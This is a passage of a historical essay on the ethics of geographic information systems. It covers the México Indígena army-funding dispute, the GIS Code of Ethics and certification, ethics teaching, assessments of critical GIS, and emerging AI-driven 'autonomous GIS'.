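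The new map soon helped Tiltepec's authorities examine an error that the land registry had made in 2007 in the village's boundary with a neighbour, and raise it with officials. Other villages used their maps to argue for lower property taxes or to plan conservation areas. As in Milwaukee, the government had the final decision, but the villages gained practical benefits from maps they had not had before.

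### UNOSJO's complaint and the researchers' reply

On 14 January 2009, the Union of Organizations of the Sierra Juárez of Oaxaca (UNOSJO), an indigenous organisation, accused the project of "geopiracy". *Zapotec Indigenous People in Mexico Demand Transparency from U.S. Scholar* (Araujo 2009) reproduces its bulletin in full. UNOSJO had met the team in August 2006 and joined some early activities. It said that Herlihy had named several universities and the Mexican environment ministry as partners but had not mentioned the FMSO, even when people expressly asked him how the team would use the data. UNOSJO then withdrew because it found the project's intentions unclear, and two other villages also dropped out.

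Herlihy and his colleagues rejected nearly all of this in a long reply. The two sides disagreed about far more than the money:

| Question | UNOSJO | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Did villagers know about the army's money? | No, the researchers left it out | Yes, the researchers explained it in every assembly, on slides where there was electricity |
| Why did UNOSJO leave the project? | It distrusted the project's unclear aims | The team stopped working with it because of its part in Oaxaca's political conflict |
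| Did the maps serve a military programme? | Yes, they fed a database for the army's Human Terrain System | No, the project had no link to that programme and no military purpose |
| What happened to personal data? | A database linked villagers' names to their plots | Nobody outside the research team ever saw personal data |
| Who could speak for the villages? | UNOSJO could raise the alarm for the region | Only each village's own assembly could |

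The Human Terrain System placed social scientists, mostly anthropologists, with American combat units. UNOSJO's claim that the Oaxaca maps were tied to it is weak, because UNOSJO offered no document showing a link and the researchers had published a severe criticism of the programme the year before.

But the army could get the maps without a secret link. The American Geographical Society's *Developing Guidelines for Ethical Conduct of Foreign Field Research* required expeditions to make any results they released freely available to everyone, including US government agencies. The researchers saw this openness as a safeguard because it ruled out secret intelligence work, but publication does not protect a village that is worried about the army. UNOSJO also pointed out that the project's website was only in English, so officers at Fort Leavenworth could read it more easily than most people in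 Tiltepec.

The critics had some reason to think the funder cared about land records. *Geographic Controversy over the Bowman Expeditions / México Indígena*, a page of links that the geographer Zoltán Grossman compiled, names Geoffrey Demarest as the FMSO's representative on the project. In 2003 Demarest had written a paper on Colombia subtitled "the Correlation between Land Data and Strategy". The paper is evidence of his interests, but it doesn't show whether anyone in the army ever used a map of Tiltepec.

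The researchers were also not entirely consistent about the project's funding. An early note on its website described the FMSO as "one of several sponsors", while Herlihy's reply called it the main source. Both descriptions can be true, but a villager who heard only the first would have had a different idea of whose project it was.

### Tiltepec's own statement

For a time, the researchers' best evidence was a meeting in Tiltepec on 13 December 2008. UNOSJO's director, Aldo González, presented his accusations to the assembly, and Herlihy and his student John Kelly answered them over four hours. By Herlihy's account, they offered to take the map off the website and destroy the copies, but the commissioner who led the assembly thanked them, asked them to continue their work, and reprimanded UNOSJO for waiting two years to raise its concerns. The AGS wrote that it could seek "no higher endorsement".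 Herlihy added that none of the villages had complained directly to the team.

On 17 March 2009, San Miguel Tiltepec's municipal police agent and the president of its communal lands commission wrote in *To the general public* (2009) that the researchers had deceived the assembly and had never told the village that the FMSO was funding the project or receiving its data. They demanded that the project stop using the information, return it, destroy its own copies, remove everything from the internet and apologise.

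This is hard to reconcile with the December meeting. Herlihy does not name the commissioner who thanked him, and a new commissioner may have taken over at the new year. The assembly may also have changed its mind once people had time to discuss what González had told them. Either way, the December thanks came after two years of fieldwork, so they cannot show that villagers knew about the army when they first agreed to the fieldwork in 2006.

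Yagila, the other village in Oaxaca, took longer to object. In July 2011, according to Valdivieso (2011) in *U.S. army's geo-piracy in Oaxacan communities condemned*, its authorities and those of four neighbouring villages declared that the team had concealed the army's participation. Their declaration weakened the argument that UNOSJO was an outside group stirring up trouble without representing anyone. Ryan reports in *Mapping Controversy in Oaxaca* that UNOSJO had 24 affiliated communities. The neighbouring villages also had their own interest, because a map that fixes one village's boundary fixes part of the next village's too.

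The strongest evidence for disclosure comes from outside Oaxaca. The Kansas newspaper had reported the Defense Department's money in 2006, so the funding was public in the United States. In the Huasteca, the team introduced an FMSO representative at the first workshop with the villages. Neither fact shows what people heard in Oaxaca. Herlihy suggested that other assemblies might have refused to take part because of the funding, but he was guessing.

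Both sides could be telling the truth as they remember it. Someone who made a slide listing the FMSO among half a dozen universities and ministries would consider that disclosure. Villagers listening in a mixture of Spanish and Zapotec might not have understood that one of the sponsors was the US Army. Minutes or recordings of the 2006 assemblies could settle the matter, but neither side's published statements include any.

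### The geographical societies

The AGS stood by the project and continued it. It had already sent expeditions to the Antilles, Colombia, Jordan and Kazakhstan, and Dobson later won a share of about $1.8 million from the Pentagon's Minerva programme to study indigenous communities in Central America, as Upside Down World's *Central America* reported. By 2014, the AGS's disclosure of army funding was hard to fault. Finn, a critic of the expeditions, found a line about it at the bottom of each expedition's web page.

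In March 2009 the geographers Joe Bryan and Joel Wainwright asked a separate body, the Association of American Geographers (AAG), to investigate whether Herlihy had revealed his funding when he obtained consent, how far the FMSO had shaped the research, and how much its staff had received. Twenty-six members had signed their letter by the time the executive committee met. Bryan and Wainwright (2009) told colleagues in a follow-up letter that the committee had voted unanimously to set up a task force on the AAG's ethics statement. They welcomed this as a first step but doubted that such a narrow task would address Tiltepec's concerns.

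Their doubt was justified, because the association changed its rules without ruling on the México Indígena case, and none of Bryan and Wainwright's questions got an official answer. Michael Goodchild and Alexander Murphy led the task force, whose members included Sarah Elwood, and it finished within the year. Under the AAG's *Statement on Professional Ethics* (2009), researchers should tell local participants, before they take part, what a project is for and how the data will eventually be used. Ethics boards should review the disclosure of funding, and geographers should take particular care with map data that could harm a community. These are the right rules for a case like México Indígena. An AAG committee later named the expeditions among the reasons for its own inquiry, in *Geography and Engagement with the Military* (2019).

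Even full disclosure would not have settled whether villages are safer on the map or off it. Herlihy argued that when indigenous people are missing from maps, outsiders see empty land to exploit, and his record in Panama and Honduras gave him good grounds. UNOSJO thought that somebody could later use the same knowledge against the villages. Both dangers are real, and which is greater depends on who wants the land and what they already know about it.

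Tiltepec's authorities also objected because the village had never asked for the research. Its people chose the place names and sites on the map, but Herlihy had chosen the subject and method before he arrived. The authorities wanted indigenous communities to decide for themselves what research takes place among them and who does it.

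## Codes, certification, teaching and military work, 2003 to 2026

The rules the AAG adopted in 2009 apply to research. Most people who use GIS for a living work for governments, utilities and consultancies, where no ethics board reviews their projects. The closest thing they have to shared rules is the GIS Code of Ethics, which American practitioners and academics completed in 2003. The GIS Certification Institute (GISCI) requires everyone it certifies to sign the code.

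### From a proposal to a credential

William Craig, who later co-edited the 2002 collection on community mapping, called for a code in 1993 in the journal of the Urban and Regional Information Systems Association (URISA). He had studied other organisations' codes to see what GIS could borrow. He later chaired URISA's four-person task force, which wrote the Code and opened it to public comment twice in 2002. Dozens of people responded, according to a note in GISCI's *A GIS Code of Ethics*. Steins (2002) reported in *GIS Code Of Ethics*, a notice on a planning website, that some people had wanted more time and that the latest version would stay open for comment until 15 November.

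The Code's bibliography lists none of the critics of the 1990s, but it includes a paper that twelve students wrote in 2001 for a University of Wisconsin course called "GIS and Society". Craig knew the critics' arguments well, since he had co-written the report on the 1998 Santa Barbara workshop.

Certification was harder to arrange. According to GISCI's own history, a URISA committee began considering an exam in 1997, but GIS jobs vary so much that people could not agree on what to test. In 2001 three committee members proposed awarding points for education, experience and contributions to the profession instead. GISCI began taking applications on that basis in 2004 and added an exam later. Practitioners agreed on a code of ethics well before an exam, probably because the Code is general enough to suit nearly any GIS job.

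Applicants who signed the form in GISCI's *Code of Ethics & Rules of Conduct* (2006) declared that they were already "in full compliance". They sign again each time they renew, which is now every three years.

### What the Code and the Rules require

The Code starts from the principle that people should treat others with respect and never merely as means to an end. Robert Lake had used much the same principle in 1993 to condemn GIS altogether. Craig and his colleagues evidently thought an analyst could respect people while storing data about them as rows in a table, if she took certain precautions.

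The duties fall into four groups: to society, to employers and funders, to colleagues and the profession, and to individuals. Society comes first when they conflict. GISCI later wrote a second document, GISCI's *Rules of Conduct for Certified GIS Professionals (GISPs)*, to turn these aims into more specific instructions. On several points that mattered to the critics, the Rules ask for less than the Code does:

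| Critics' concern | Code | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decide without the people affected | Strive for broad citizen involvement, from defining the problem to making the decision | Listen to individuals' comments and complaints |
| Joining data sets exposes people | Take special care with what geocoding or combined databases reveal about someone | Protect privacy in general |
| People cannot escape the database | Let individuals withhold consent, for example | Let them remove themselves unless the law or a greater social good prevents it |
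| Maps hide the judgements behind them | Be open about the limits of data, assumptions and methods | Record each data set's source, date, projection and a contact |

Anyone can accuse a certified person of breaching either document, but the Code's broader duties would be hard to enforce. Its duty to involve citizens applies only as far as this is "possible, feasible, and advisable". If the council's analyst never spoke to the families near the spring, she could answer that her employer had not given her time.

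The rule about recording sources is more useful because it is easy to check. An analyst who follows it labels the flood layer with its date and the agency that drew it, which answers part of what Taylor and Overton asked in 1991. The rule doesn't help with the spring, because no layer records it.

The privacy rules largely repeat the fair information principles, which Curry had criticised for protecting a person's own record but not the profile of their neighbourhood. The Code's warning about geocoding goes further and closely fits Curry's concern, but it gives no guidance on what to do with a sensitive fact once the software has revealed it. David DiBiase, who taught GIS at Pennsylvania State University and became the main advocate of teaching ethics to GIS practitioners, notes in *Professional and Practical Ethics of GIS&T* (2017) that neither document mentions location tracking or geographic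 profiling by name.

### Complaints and penalties

Anyone may file a complaint against a certified person. A certified person who sees another breaking the rules has to raise it with them first, and must file a complaint if that fails and the breach is serious. GISCI's ethics officer and ethics committee then review the case, sometimes with a hearing. Obermeyer (2021), in *Ethics for Certified Geospatial Professionals*, lists six possible penalties, from mildest to harshest:

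1. An admonition, which is a warning.
2. Private censure, in which GISCI tells both parties that a violation occurred.
3. Public censure, in which GISCI gives the offender's name and offence to the news media.
4. Probation, during which another violation may bring a heavier penalty.
5. Suspension of the certificate.
6. Permanent loss of the certificate.

Obermeyer reports that at least one GISCI-certified professional has faced charges. GISCI gave no details, citing confidentiality, so outsiders cannot tell how many complaints it has received, what they were about, or whether any led to a penalty. Confidentiality protects people from false accusations, but it also prevents other analysts from learning the limits of acceptable conduct from past cases, as lawyers learn from past rulings. GISCI could fix much of this by publishing short case summaries without names.

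Even the harshest penalty, loss of certification, is fairly mild, because certification is voluntary and someone who loses it can keep working with GIS. Analysts who never applied are outside the system, and GISCI's *Reporting an Ethics Violation* leaves complaints about them to "other channels".

Employers, who choose most of the projects, face no penalties either. GISCI endorses employers that encourage certification and pay their staff's fees. In *An Update on the GISCI* (Spicci, 2024), GISCI's executive director, Tony Spicci, says these employers should ideally also do at least one of six other things. One of the six is striving to meet GISCI's ethical standards, but an employer could pay for some training instead.

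### The conscience clause

In its first rule, GISCI begins with the aim that GIS should benefit society and individuals within the law. It then concedes that some GIS work may harm people while advancing government policies that some citizens find "morally questionable", and leaves the decision to take part in such work to "individual conscience".

The clause dates from the institute's early years and was still the first rule on GISCI's website in April 2025. The Code's page still linked to the Rules in September 2026, so the clause is very probably still in force.

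There is a reasonable case for the clause. GISCI certifies people who disagree about wars, borders and policing, and if it banned harmful government work, it would have to decide which policies were immoral. Many of its applicants work for governments or for consultants that governments hire, and a ban might well drive them away. The clause also implies that GISCI will not punish anyone for refusing such work.

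But the Code does little for someone who wants to refuse work. It says GIS professionals should accept an employer's decisions unless they are illegal or unethical, so an analyst who objects to a project has to persuade her manager that it is unethical. Under the most relevant rule in her profession, her objection is a personal matter, and the manager can respect it and still give her job to somebody else.

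DiBiase describes a teaching case that shows what the remaining rules cover. An intelligence analyst has to predict how many civilians a pre-emptive missile strike would kill. She breaks several rules about honesty if she lowers the number to please a commander, but probably breaks none if her prediction is accurate, whatever the commander does next. This is defensible because an accurate figure might stop the strike, whereas a refusal might pass the work to someone less careful. Still, it means GISCI's only answer to Neil Smith's charge about the Gulf War is that each analyst should decide for herself.

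The analyst in this case works in geospatial intelligence, which uses maps and satellite images for military and security purposes. It was becoming a profession in its own right as URISA was finishing the Code. The successor to the Defense Mapping Agency took the name National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2003, and the field now has its own professional body, the United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation. Obermeyer thought this work clearly raised ethical questions, but she gave the foundation only a brief note because it was still building its membership. Because the field has its own body, the people most likely to face the dilemma in GISCI's first rule may never deal with GISCI. *Becoming a GISP* (Spicci, 2025) reports that 44 percent of GISCI's exam candidates come from government and 42 percent from consulting firms, but it does not settle the question because it gives no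 separate figure for defence.

Academic geographers have treated military ties more as a matter for the whole profession. The AAG responded to the dispute over México Indígena with rules on disclosure, and one of its committees later examined military ties in general. Disclosure suits fieldwork because a village that knows the army is paying can turn the researchers away, but it would not help people living near a missile's target, who cannot refuse. For that kind of work, a profession has to either set a collective limit or leave the decision to each member's conscience, as GISCI did.

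### How many people sign

*The GIS Professional Ethics Project* (DiBiase, Goranson and colleagues, 2009) put the number of certified professionals at over 4,500 by mid-2009. Obermeyer lists 10,800 by 2020 in her table, although she writes in her text that there were just over 10,000 in January 2021. She also cites a forecast, which GISCI attributed to the US Department of Labor, that the country would employ 675,000 geospatial professionals by 2020. The 10,800 in her table would be about 1.6 percent of that workforce.

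Neither number is very reliable. The 675,000 is a second-hand forecast, and the 10,800 may include people outside the United States and people whose certificates had expired. But even if the workforce were half the forecast, the certified share would still be only about 3 percent.

The certified share has probably not changed much since. GISCI announced 207 newly certified professionals in January 2026 and another 195 after the June exam (GISCI, 2026). If it has certified about 400 people a year since 2020, the total is now around 13,000, or 1.9 percent of the same forecast. At that rate, reaching one worker in ten would take more than 130 years.

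The Code reaches some people who never apply for the certificate. IGIC, a nonprofit membership organisation, has adopted it as guidance for its members, as IGIC's *Code of Ethics* explains. The American Society for Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing (ASPRS) had a separate code with no duties to individuals in society. In 2024 ASPRS joined GISCI's board and decided to phase out its own GIS certificates, so GIS specialists who would once have signed the weaker ASPRS code may now sign GISCI's.

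### Rule-following and the ethics cases

Two critics doubted the value of a code long before this one existed. In 1991 Michael Curry warned, in a passage DiBiase quotes, that such codes might offer only an "illusion of order" and would probably just teach people to follow rules. Jeremy Crampton developed the objection in 1995, complaining that people in GIS and cartography had come to equate ethics with good conduct, such as meeting standards of accuracy. He called this view internalist because it judges work by the profession's own standards. An externalist view would also consider the work's context. In the clinic example, an internalist would check that the analyst had measured parcel C correctly, and an externalist would also ask why the council never talked to the families who use the spring.

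Craig's task force anticipated part of this. It listed good actions instead of forbidden ones, because people tend to assume that anything missing from a list of prohibitions is allowed. The introduction to the Rules gives a similar warning. GISCI's example, however, is a strongly internalist problem, in which a person claims education points for conference sessions they skipped.

DiBiase responded to Crampton by teaching people to reason about hard cases. In 2007 the NSF funded him and three colleagues to write cases for GIS students. One of the three was Dawn Wright, who had co-written the 1997 paper on whether GIS is a tool or a science. Fifteen cases were online by 2017. Students work through them with a seven-step guide by the philosopher Michael Davis. They state the problem, check the facts, identify the people, laws and rules involved, list their options, test each one, choose, and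 consider how to avoid the same problem in future. The tests include whether they could defend the choice in public and whether they would still approve of it if it affected them badly.

One case is based on a real plan. In 2007 Michael Downing, a Los Angeles police commander, told a US Senate committee that his department wanted to map the city's Muslim communities and identify any that might be susceptible to violent extremism. Three Muslim groups and the American Civil Liberties Union objected that this was religious profiling. In the case, a certified GIS professional who directs a research centre at the University of Southern California must decide whether to bid for the work.

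DiBiase and colleagues publish an analysis that one of them, Christopher Goranson, wrote as a student in the Penn State seminar. He considered bidding, declining, asking the police to change the project, and separating the centre from the university. He chose to seek changes that would rule out profiling, and said he would not bid unless he was confident the project respected people's rights and privacy.

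This answer is thoughtful, but it did not come from the Rules. Goranson cited GISCI's first rule as relevant and quoted the part about harm, but left out the sentence that makes participation a matter of conscience. The current Rules also forbid religious discrimination in professional work, which looks like a better reason to refuse than any he cited. The police department dropped the plan in November 2007 after public protest, much as Lotus had dropped its household profiles.

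The case method partly answers Crampton's objection. He wanted internal and external judgements to correct each other, and DiBiase presents moral reasoning as a way of doing that. The cases make students look beyond accuracy, but most of the outside opinions that Davis's tests call for come from colleagues, professional bodies and employers' lawyers, and students only imagine how the people on the map would feel. The guide would be closer to what Crampton wanted if it included a step where students asked those people.

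Nearly 300 graduate students had used the cases in a required Penn State workshop by 2017. Questionnaires from before and after the workshop suggested that the students had become more aware of ethical problems and more convinced that GIS courses should teach ethics. The results are encouraging, but they come from the people who ran the project and do not show what the students did at work afterwards.

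### Ethics in GIS courses

Ethics has formally been part of the GIS curriculum since 2006, when the university consortium UCGIS produced a Body of Knowledge, a guide to what GIS programmes should teach. The guide covered 329 topics and included "ethical aspects" among the core units for every programme. Students who studied *Codes of ethics for geospatial professionals* (DiBiase, DeMers and colleagues, 2006) were supposed to be able to compare GISCI's guidelines with those of ASPRS.

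The reference work that contains Obermeyer's list of penalties also includes writing by critics in its later online edition. In *GIS and Critical Ethics* (2018), Crampton argues that spatial data can conceal some things while allowing claims about others, and that ethical critique is practical and political rather than abstract.

How teachers use this material is much less clear. DiBiase cites a 2014 study in which Thomas Wikle and Todd Fagin compared 312 GIS syllabi from American colleges and universities. The study gave no evidence that the courses included professional ethics or critical perspectives. However, Wikle and Fagin cautioned that a topic missing from a syllabus may still come up in class, and it is unclear from DiBiase's summary whether they looked specifically for ethics. Obermeyer wrote in 2021 that few college GIS courses discuss professional ethics, but she relied on DiBiase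 and cited no newer survey.

American computer science degrees have to cover social and ethical issues to gain accreditation. DiBiase and colleagues cite a 2005 survey of a quarter of the accredited programmes, which found that 55 percent ran their own ethics course, 30 percent covered the subject within other computing courses, and 15 percent left it to another department. Most GIS programmes have no comparable accreditor. The Penn State workshop ran year after year partly because the university requires all its graduate students to train in responsible research and practice. Teachers can more easily ignore a recommendation in the Body of Knowledge, especially if they already have too much to fit in. Davis suggested adding short ethical problems to existing technical lessons, and DiBiase and his colleagues designed their cases to work that way.

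GISCI's exam adds only a little pressure to study ethics. About eight of its 100 scored questions cover professional practice, and some of those may not concern ethics. GISCI chose the content by studying the work that certified people already do. This is a sensible way to test competence, but it makes the exam unlikely to include questions about whether that work should change.

In 1995 Harlan Onsrud, who later helped with the Code, suggested presenting GIS professionals with difficult scenarios to find out whether they agreed about right and wrong. According to DiBiase, nobody had checked the Code against practitioners' views in this way by 2017. A researcher could start by giving the fifteen cases to certified and uncertified analysts and comparing their answers, though any difference may arise because more careful people choose to get certified.

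## What lasted, and competing explanations, 2006 to 2026

In 2006, ten years after Initiative 19's specialists met in Minnesota, O'Sullivan reviewed progress on its seven themes. He found clear progress on three: community use of GIS, gender, and privacy and ethics. He covered the other four briefly, partly for lack of space and partly because he had less to report. Two of them, environmental justice and global change, were perhaps too broad to organise a research programme around. Several groups had worked on alternative kinds of GIS, but their work was unconnected. The largest gap was still the social history of GIS that Sheppard had asked for in 1995.

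### Two later meetings

In April 2008 six geographers discussed O'Sullivan's review at a conference in Boston. *Theory, Practice, and History in Critical GIS* (Wilson, Poore and colleagues, 2009) contains their statements. By then people called the field critical GIS, meaning research that uses or studies GIS while questioning its assumptions and its effects on power. O'Sullivan said only "a brave observer" would claim that critical GIS had much impact on either human geography or GIScience. He and Francis Harvey complained that hardly anyone had studied how adopting GIS changes the way companies and governments behave. Without such studies, it is very hard to tell whether the critique changed practice.

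Nadine Schuurman sorted eleven years of GIScience papers by subject and found that only 49 of 792 in the five leading journals (6 percent) dealt with GIS and society, even on a broad definition. In a series of conference volumes, only 2 of 222 did. She and Mei-Po Kwan had earlier found about 4 percent, but they used different journals and categories, so the two figures don't show a trend.

In October 2014 thirty researchers went back to Friday Harbor. Thatcher, Bergmann and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Critical GIS*, report that mainstream GIS researchers and important parts of human geography were largely absent. The 1993 meeting had brought together two hostile camps, but this one mostly attracted people who already agreed that GIS needed criticism. All 29 authors gave a university address. They worried that GIScience might now be beyond the reach of sceptical questions, though a meeting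 advertised as a return to critical GIS was unlikely to attract many people who disliked critical GIS. They also found that research on the political economy of GIS, meaning who pays for it and who profits, was still largely undeveloped. Wilson, in *New lines?* (2015), reached a similar conclusion about research on the social history of GIS.

### The responses so far

The dates in the third column of the table are the latest firm signs of activity.

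| Response | Began | Still operating? | Evidence that it changed practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative 19 | 1995 | No, it had a fixed term | Critics and GIS researchers worked together; nothing on analysts' work |
| Participatory GIS | 1996 | Yes (2019) | Good for skills and access to records, thin for councils' decisions |
| Masking of health locations | 1999 | Yes, with related methods (2026) | Researchers can publish safer maps; data brokers carry on as before |
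| Feminist and qualitative GIS | 2002 | Yes, in universities (2014) | New research methods; no sign that planners use them |
| GIS Code of Ethics | 2003 | Yes (2026) | Perhaps 2 to 3 percent of US practitioners sign; no published penalties |
| Ethics in the UCGIS curriculum guide | 2006 | Yes, online (2021) | A study of 312 syllabi gave no sign of it |
| Penn State ethics cases | 2007 | Yes (2017) | Students reported more awareness; nobody followed them to work |
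| AAG rules on disclosing funders | 2009 | Probably; the AAG returned to military ties in 2019 | No ruling on the case that prompted them |

Most of these responses lasted ten years, but the list overstates the critics' success because it includes only responses that left records. Nobody keeps a register of neighbourhood mapping projects that closed. Initiative 19 is also a poor test of survival, because the NCGIA never meant it to last.

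The most impressive change in practice came in *Kennedy v. City of Zanesville*, an Ohio case about racial discrimination in access to the public water supply. Thatcher and colleagues cite the case, in which maps helped residents win millions of dollars in damages. Maps suit a case like this because they let a jury see which houses have water and who lives in them. But the residents' lawyers could have thought of using maps without reading *Ground Truth*, so the case is better evidence that GIS is useful than that its critics had influence.

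### Why some responses survived

One explanation is pressure from a funder, the NSF. If Pickles remembers correctly, it pushed for the research that became Initiative 19. It later paid for Varenius and for DiBiase's ethics cases. But the NSF backed all seven of the initiative's themes, so its support alone cannot explain why community mapping flourished while the social history stalled. Its grant records would show whether it later gave much more to some themes than to others, and its letters to the NCGIA from 1993 to 1995 would show whether the initiative would have happened without that pressure.

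Another possibility is that criticism survived where somebody turned it into a method. O'Sullivan found progress on three themes, and all three gave people with GIS skills something to do, such as teaching residents to query a database or drawing a woman's path through the day. Wilson suspects that a social history offers the least to anyone who wants to tinker with GIS practice.

O'Sullivan reported little progress on environmental justice, which seems to contradict the explanation, because an analyst can easily lay toxic sites over a census map. However, he may have missed work outside critical GIS, since Thatcher and colleagues cite studies from 2001 and 2003 of hazardous releases and of air pollution in Hamilton, Canada. If so, environmental justice fits the explanation, but the critics can claim less credit for it.

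The explanation also benefits from hindsight, because any theme that succeeded has methods by now. A fairer test would be to give the 1996 proposals to analysts who don't know what became of them, ask them to rate how easily they could act on each one, and compare the ratings with what survived.

New academic posts may also help explain what lasted, because they let Schuurman, Elwood and Ghose teach the subject and train students. O'Sullivan's account of the missing social history fits this explanation well, since work on that theme stalled when the few people doing it moved to other research. Kwan told the Boston panel that younger researchers had never experienced a conflict between GIS and qualitative methods.

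Britain offers a rough comparison, because Wilson knew of no similar appointments there. Three of the 29 authors from the 2014 meeting nevertheless worked in Britain, one of them at Newcastle, but that is too few people to support a conclusion. It would be more useful to compare the later work of graduates from American departments that hired someone in GIS and society with that of graduates from similar departments that advertised such a post and failed to fill it.

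The last explanation, that mapping tools became easier to get, gives the critics the least credit. GIS was expensive, and O'Sullivan noted in a footnote that at Esri's prices it was hard to see how the software could empower anyone who didn't already have power. Volunteers founded OpenStreetMap in 2004 and Google launched its maps in 2005, after which anyone with a web browser could put points on a map. O'Sullivan wondered whether the local projects that followed were early trials of GIS-2. Pickles told Crampton and Wilson that Google offered, at least superficially, much of what he and his colleagues had wanted, though he deplored the commercialisation that came with it.

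Web maps arrived too late to explain how participatory GIS began, because Ghose had already published her Milwaukee study in 2001. They also didn't provide the official records that the Milwaukee residents had needed. But they could easily explain most of the growth in community mapping since 2005. Someone could test this by counting community mapping projects each year and noting which had a university partner or any other link to the critics. If nearly all the growth came from projects with no such link, cheap software probably caused most of it.

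On present evidence, translation into methods best explains which themes survived, and web mapping probably explains most of the wider access. The NSF seems to have mattered more to how the work began than to what lasted. The posts kept the subject going in American universities, but they cannot explain the GIS Code of Ethics, which a professional body maintains.

### Schuurman and Pickles on useful criticism

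If methods are what survive, critics should presumably learn to produce them, as Schuurman had been saying since the late 1990s. In *Critical Cartography/GISci, Social Theory, and Alternative Possible Futures*, the editors cite a study she co-wrote as their example of work that serves both critics and practitioners. The study examined where recent immigrants in Vancouver were at risk of homelessness and argued for better data.

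In Boston she proposed dropping the word "critical", because it implied that everyone else's work was uncritical and alienated the people she most wanted to reach. She preferred "theoretical GIScience". Her example was a doctoral student, Nathaniel Bell, who was looking for clusters of severe injuries. He noticed that most clustering methods assume a quantity that varies continuously, whereas a person either has a severe injury or does not. He used an older measure instead, the join count, which counts pairs of neighbouring areas that are both affected.

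Suppose a city is divided into a 10-by-10 grid, which has 180 pairs of squares that share a side. If severe injuries have occurred in 20 squares, and those squares are scattered at random, injuries should have occurred in both squares of about seven pairs. If the analyst finds twenty such pairs, the injuries are probably clustered.

This is an improvement, and it came from asking what kind of thing an injury is. But it leaves out why people in those squares get hurt and who might use the map against them. Eric Sheppard, who chaired the panel, thought the new name could backfire. He argued in *Theory, Practice, and History in Critical GIS* that GIS researchers already had their own idea of what "theoretical" meant and would go on using it. He also warned that consensus often comes at the expense of the weaker party.

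Pickles told Crampton and Wilson that from the start he had wanted a "thorough-going ideological critique" of the place of technology and social engineering in society. He said the aim was never to extend the reach of GIS, or even to make it a tool for community or indigenous mapping. The critique centred on the geographer Gunnar Olsson's argument that spatial analysis is inherently conservative because it predicts the future from data about existing conditions.

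The clinic example shows what Olsson meant. If the council estimates demand from the journeys patients make now, a district whose residents gave up on seeing a doctor will appear to need very little. More accurate records of those journeys would only make the council more confident in that estimate. An analyst would first have to doubt the records, and could then correct the error by asking people whether they would use a clinic.

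Schuurman and Pickles therefore judge criticism by different results. If the goal is to change how people do GIS, the record of feminist GIS supports Schuurman. But her own counts are awkward for her view, because GIScience papers still hardly mentioned society after critics had spent years learning the technology's language.

Success is harder to recognise on Pickles's terms, but one sign might be a cancelled project. Protesters stopped Lotus's household profiles and the Los Angeles police's map of Muslim communities, but they didn't need to know how to use a GIS or be interested in Olsson's work to do it.

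### Users who never met the debate

Most people who took up GIS never encountered the social critique. In the 1970s only a few institutions had the software, and they ran it on mainframes (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025, *GIScience in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*). Commercial packages for personal computers followed in the 1980s, and web and cloud services came later. Each step made it easier to use GIS without consulting a geographer. This is domain adoption, the uptake of a technique by fields and organisations other than the one that developed it. A planning office could buy the software with a training course that taught people how to run an overlay, but Lake's objections were in an academic journal.

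In *The Discourse and Discipline of GIS* (2007), St. Martin and Wing examined what newcomers learned about GIS. They found that textbooks, syllabi, trade journals and company websites all presented it as a single technology that improves along one path, keeps spreading and suits any problem. Their students had absorbed this view. Well over half of their geography majors hoped for a career in GIS, and one wrote that "non-GIS geographers" mostly stay in universities instead of solving everyday problems. St. Martin and Wing admit that they looked mainly where academics look, so their study describes how GIS is taught better than how local governments use it.

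Teachers often explained the spread of GIS with Everett Rogers's model of how innovations diffuse. A few innovators try something new, early adopters copy them, the majority follows, and the people who hold out longest are "laggards". St. Martin and Wing object that the model treats GIS as finished when it leaves the innovators. Under the model, a feminist who invents a new use for GIS in 2002 is a late adopter of a technology from the 1960s. The model also doesn't account well for a village that considers a map and refuses it for sound reasons.

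Adopting GIS without learning about the 1990s critique is often harmless. A water engineer can map pipes for years without meeting a problem that Lake or Curry raised. Problems start when the same office uses the same software to choose which households to disconnect, because the program doesn't alert users that they are now making decisions about people.

Teaching was the obvious way to reach these users. O'Sullivan told the Boston panel that curricula and professional codes were at least as urgent as more academic critique, and he feared that critical GIS would become "just another week of lectures". The 2014 syllabus study suggests that many courses may not have spent even a week on it.

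### The old questions in AI for geography

The next group of newcomers may not need to learn GIS. Li and colleagues set out an agenda for "autonomous GIS", in which a user asks a question in ordinary language and a language model plans the analysis, finds the data, writes the code and draws the map. One of the sixteen authors works in national security research at Oak Ridge, the laboratory where Dobson called for automated geography in 1983.

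If an officer asked such a system where to build the clinic, it would probably fetch the parcels, flood zone and slopes and recommend parcel C, with no analyst involved who might have heard about the spring. Li and colleagues foresee part of this problem, warning that agents may keep choosing the same well-known datasets, which could be dangerous in unusual cases. They suggest benchmarks, a second agent to review the work, and human experts at important points.

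They also hold that all users, expert or not, remain responsible for how they interpret and act on the results. Michael Curry had asked in *Ground Truth* who is responsible for an analysis that has many authors. This is a clear answer, but it is harsh on an officer who cannot read the workflow, and it places little responsibility on the developer and the data supplier.

Privacy has lasted better than the other old questions. Li and colleagues list protecting personal information among their research topics, and *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS* (2026) reviews ethical and privacy risks in AI systems of this kind. *Philosophical Foundations of GeoAI* (Janowicz, 2023) cites a comparison of 22 sets of AI ethics guidelines, of which 18 covered privacy but only one considered cultural differences.

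The charge about knowledge has survived in a narrower form, as a concern about biased training data. Janowicz reports that six countries in Europe and North America supplied 60 percent of the images with known locations in one widely used collection. In another, 1 percent came from China and 2.1 percent from India. More photographs from India would reduce the imbalance, but they would not help the family that would rather not tell a council officer about the spring. Janowicz goes further than most by identifying an assumption of data science, that people can gain knowledge "without insight" from models whose workings they cannot inspect. Taylor made much the same complaint about GIS in 1990, when he accused its users of mistaking information for knowledge.

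Olsson's argument has returned too, apparently by another route. *Unbox Responsible GeoAI* (2026), which is about mapping disasters, warns of "spatial redlining". A model trained on past records may direct help first to wealthy neighbourhoods because it has the most data about them. The paper recommends blurring people's locations and endorses the CARE principles for data (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics). Authority to control is close to what San Miguel Tiltepec demanded in 2009. It would let a community withhold its data, but that could leave the community out of the model used to decide where to send help.

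Questions about war and ownership have received the least attention. Someone in the Boston audience asked the panel about the war effort, sixteen years after Neil Smith's essay on the Gulf War. Li and colleagues' long list of research topics for the next five years includes energy use, privacy and training analysts in AI ethics, but not military uses or who will own the systems.

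## How machine learning met social critique, 1997 to 2022

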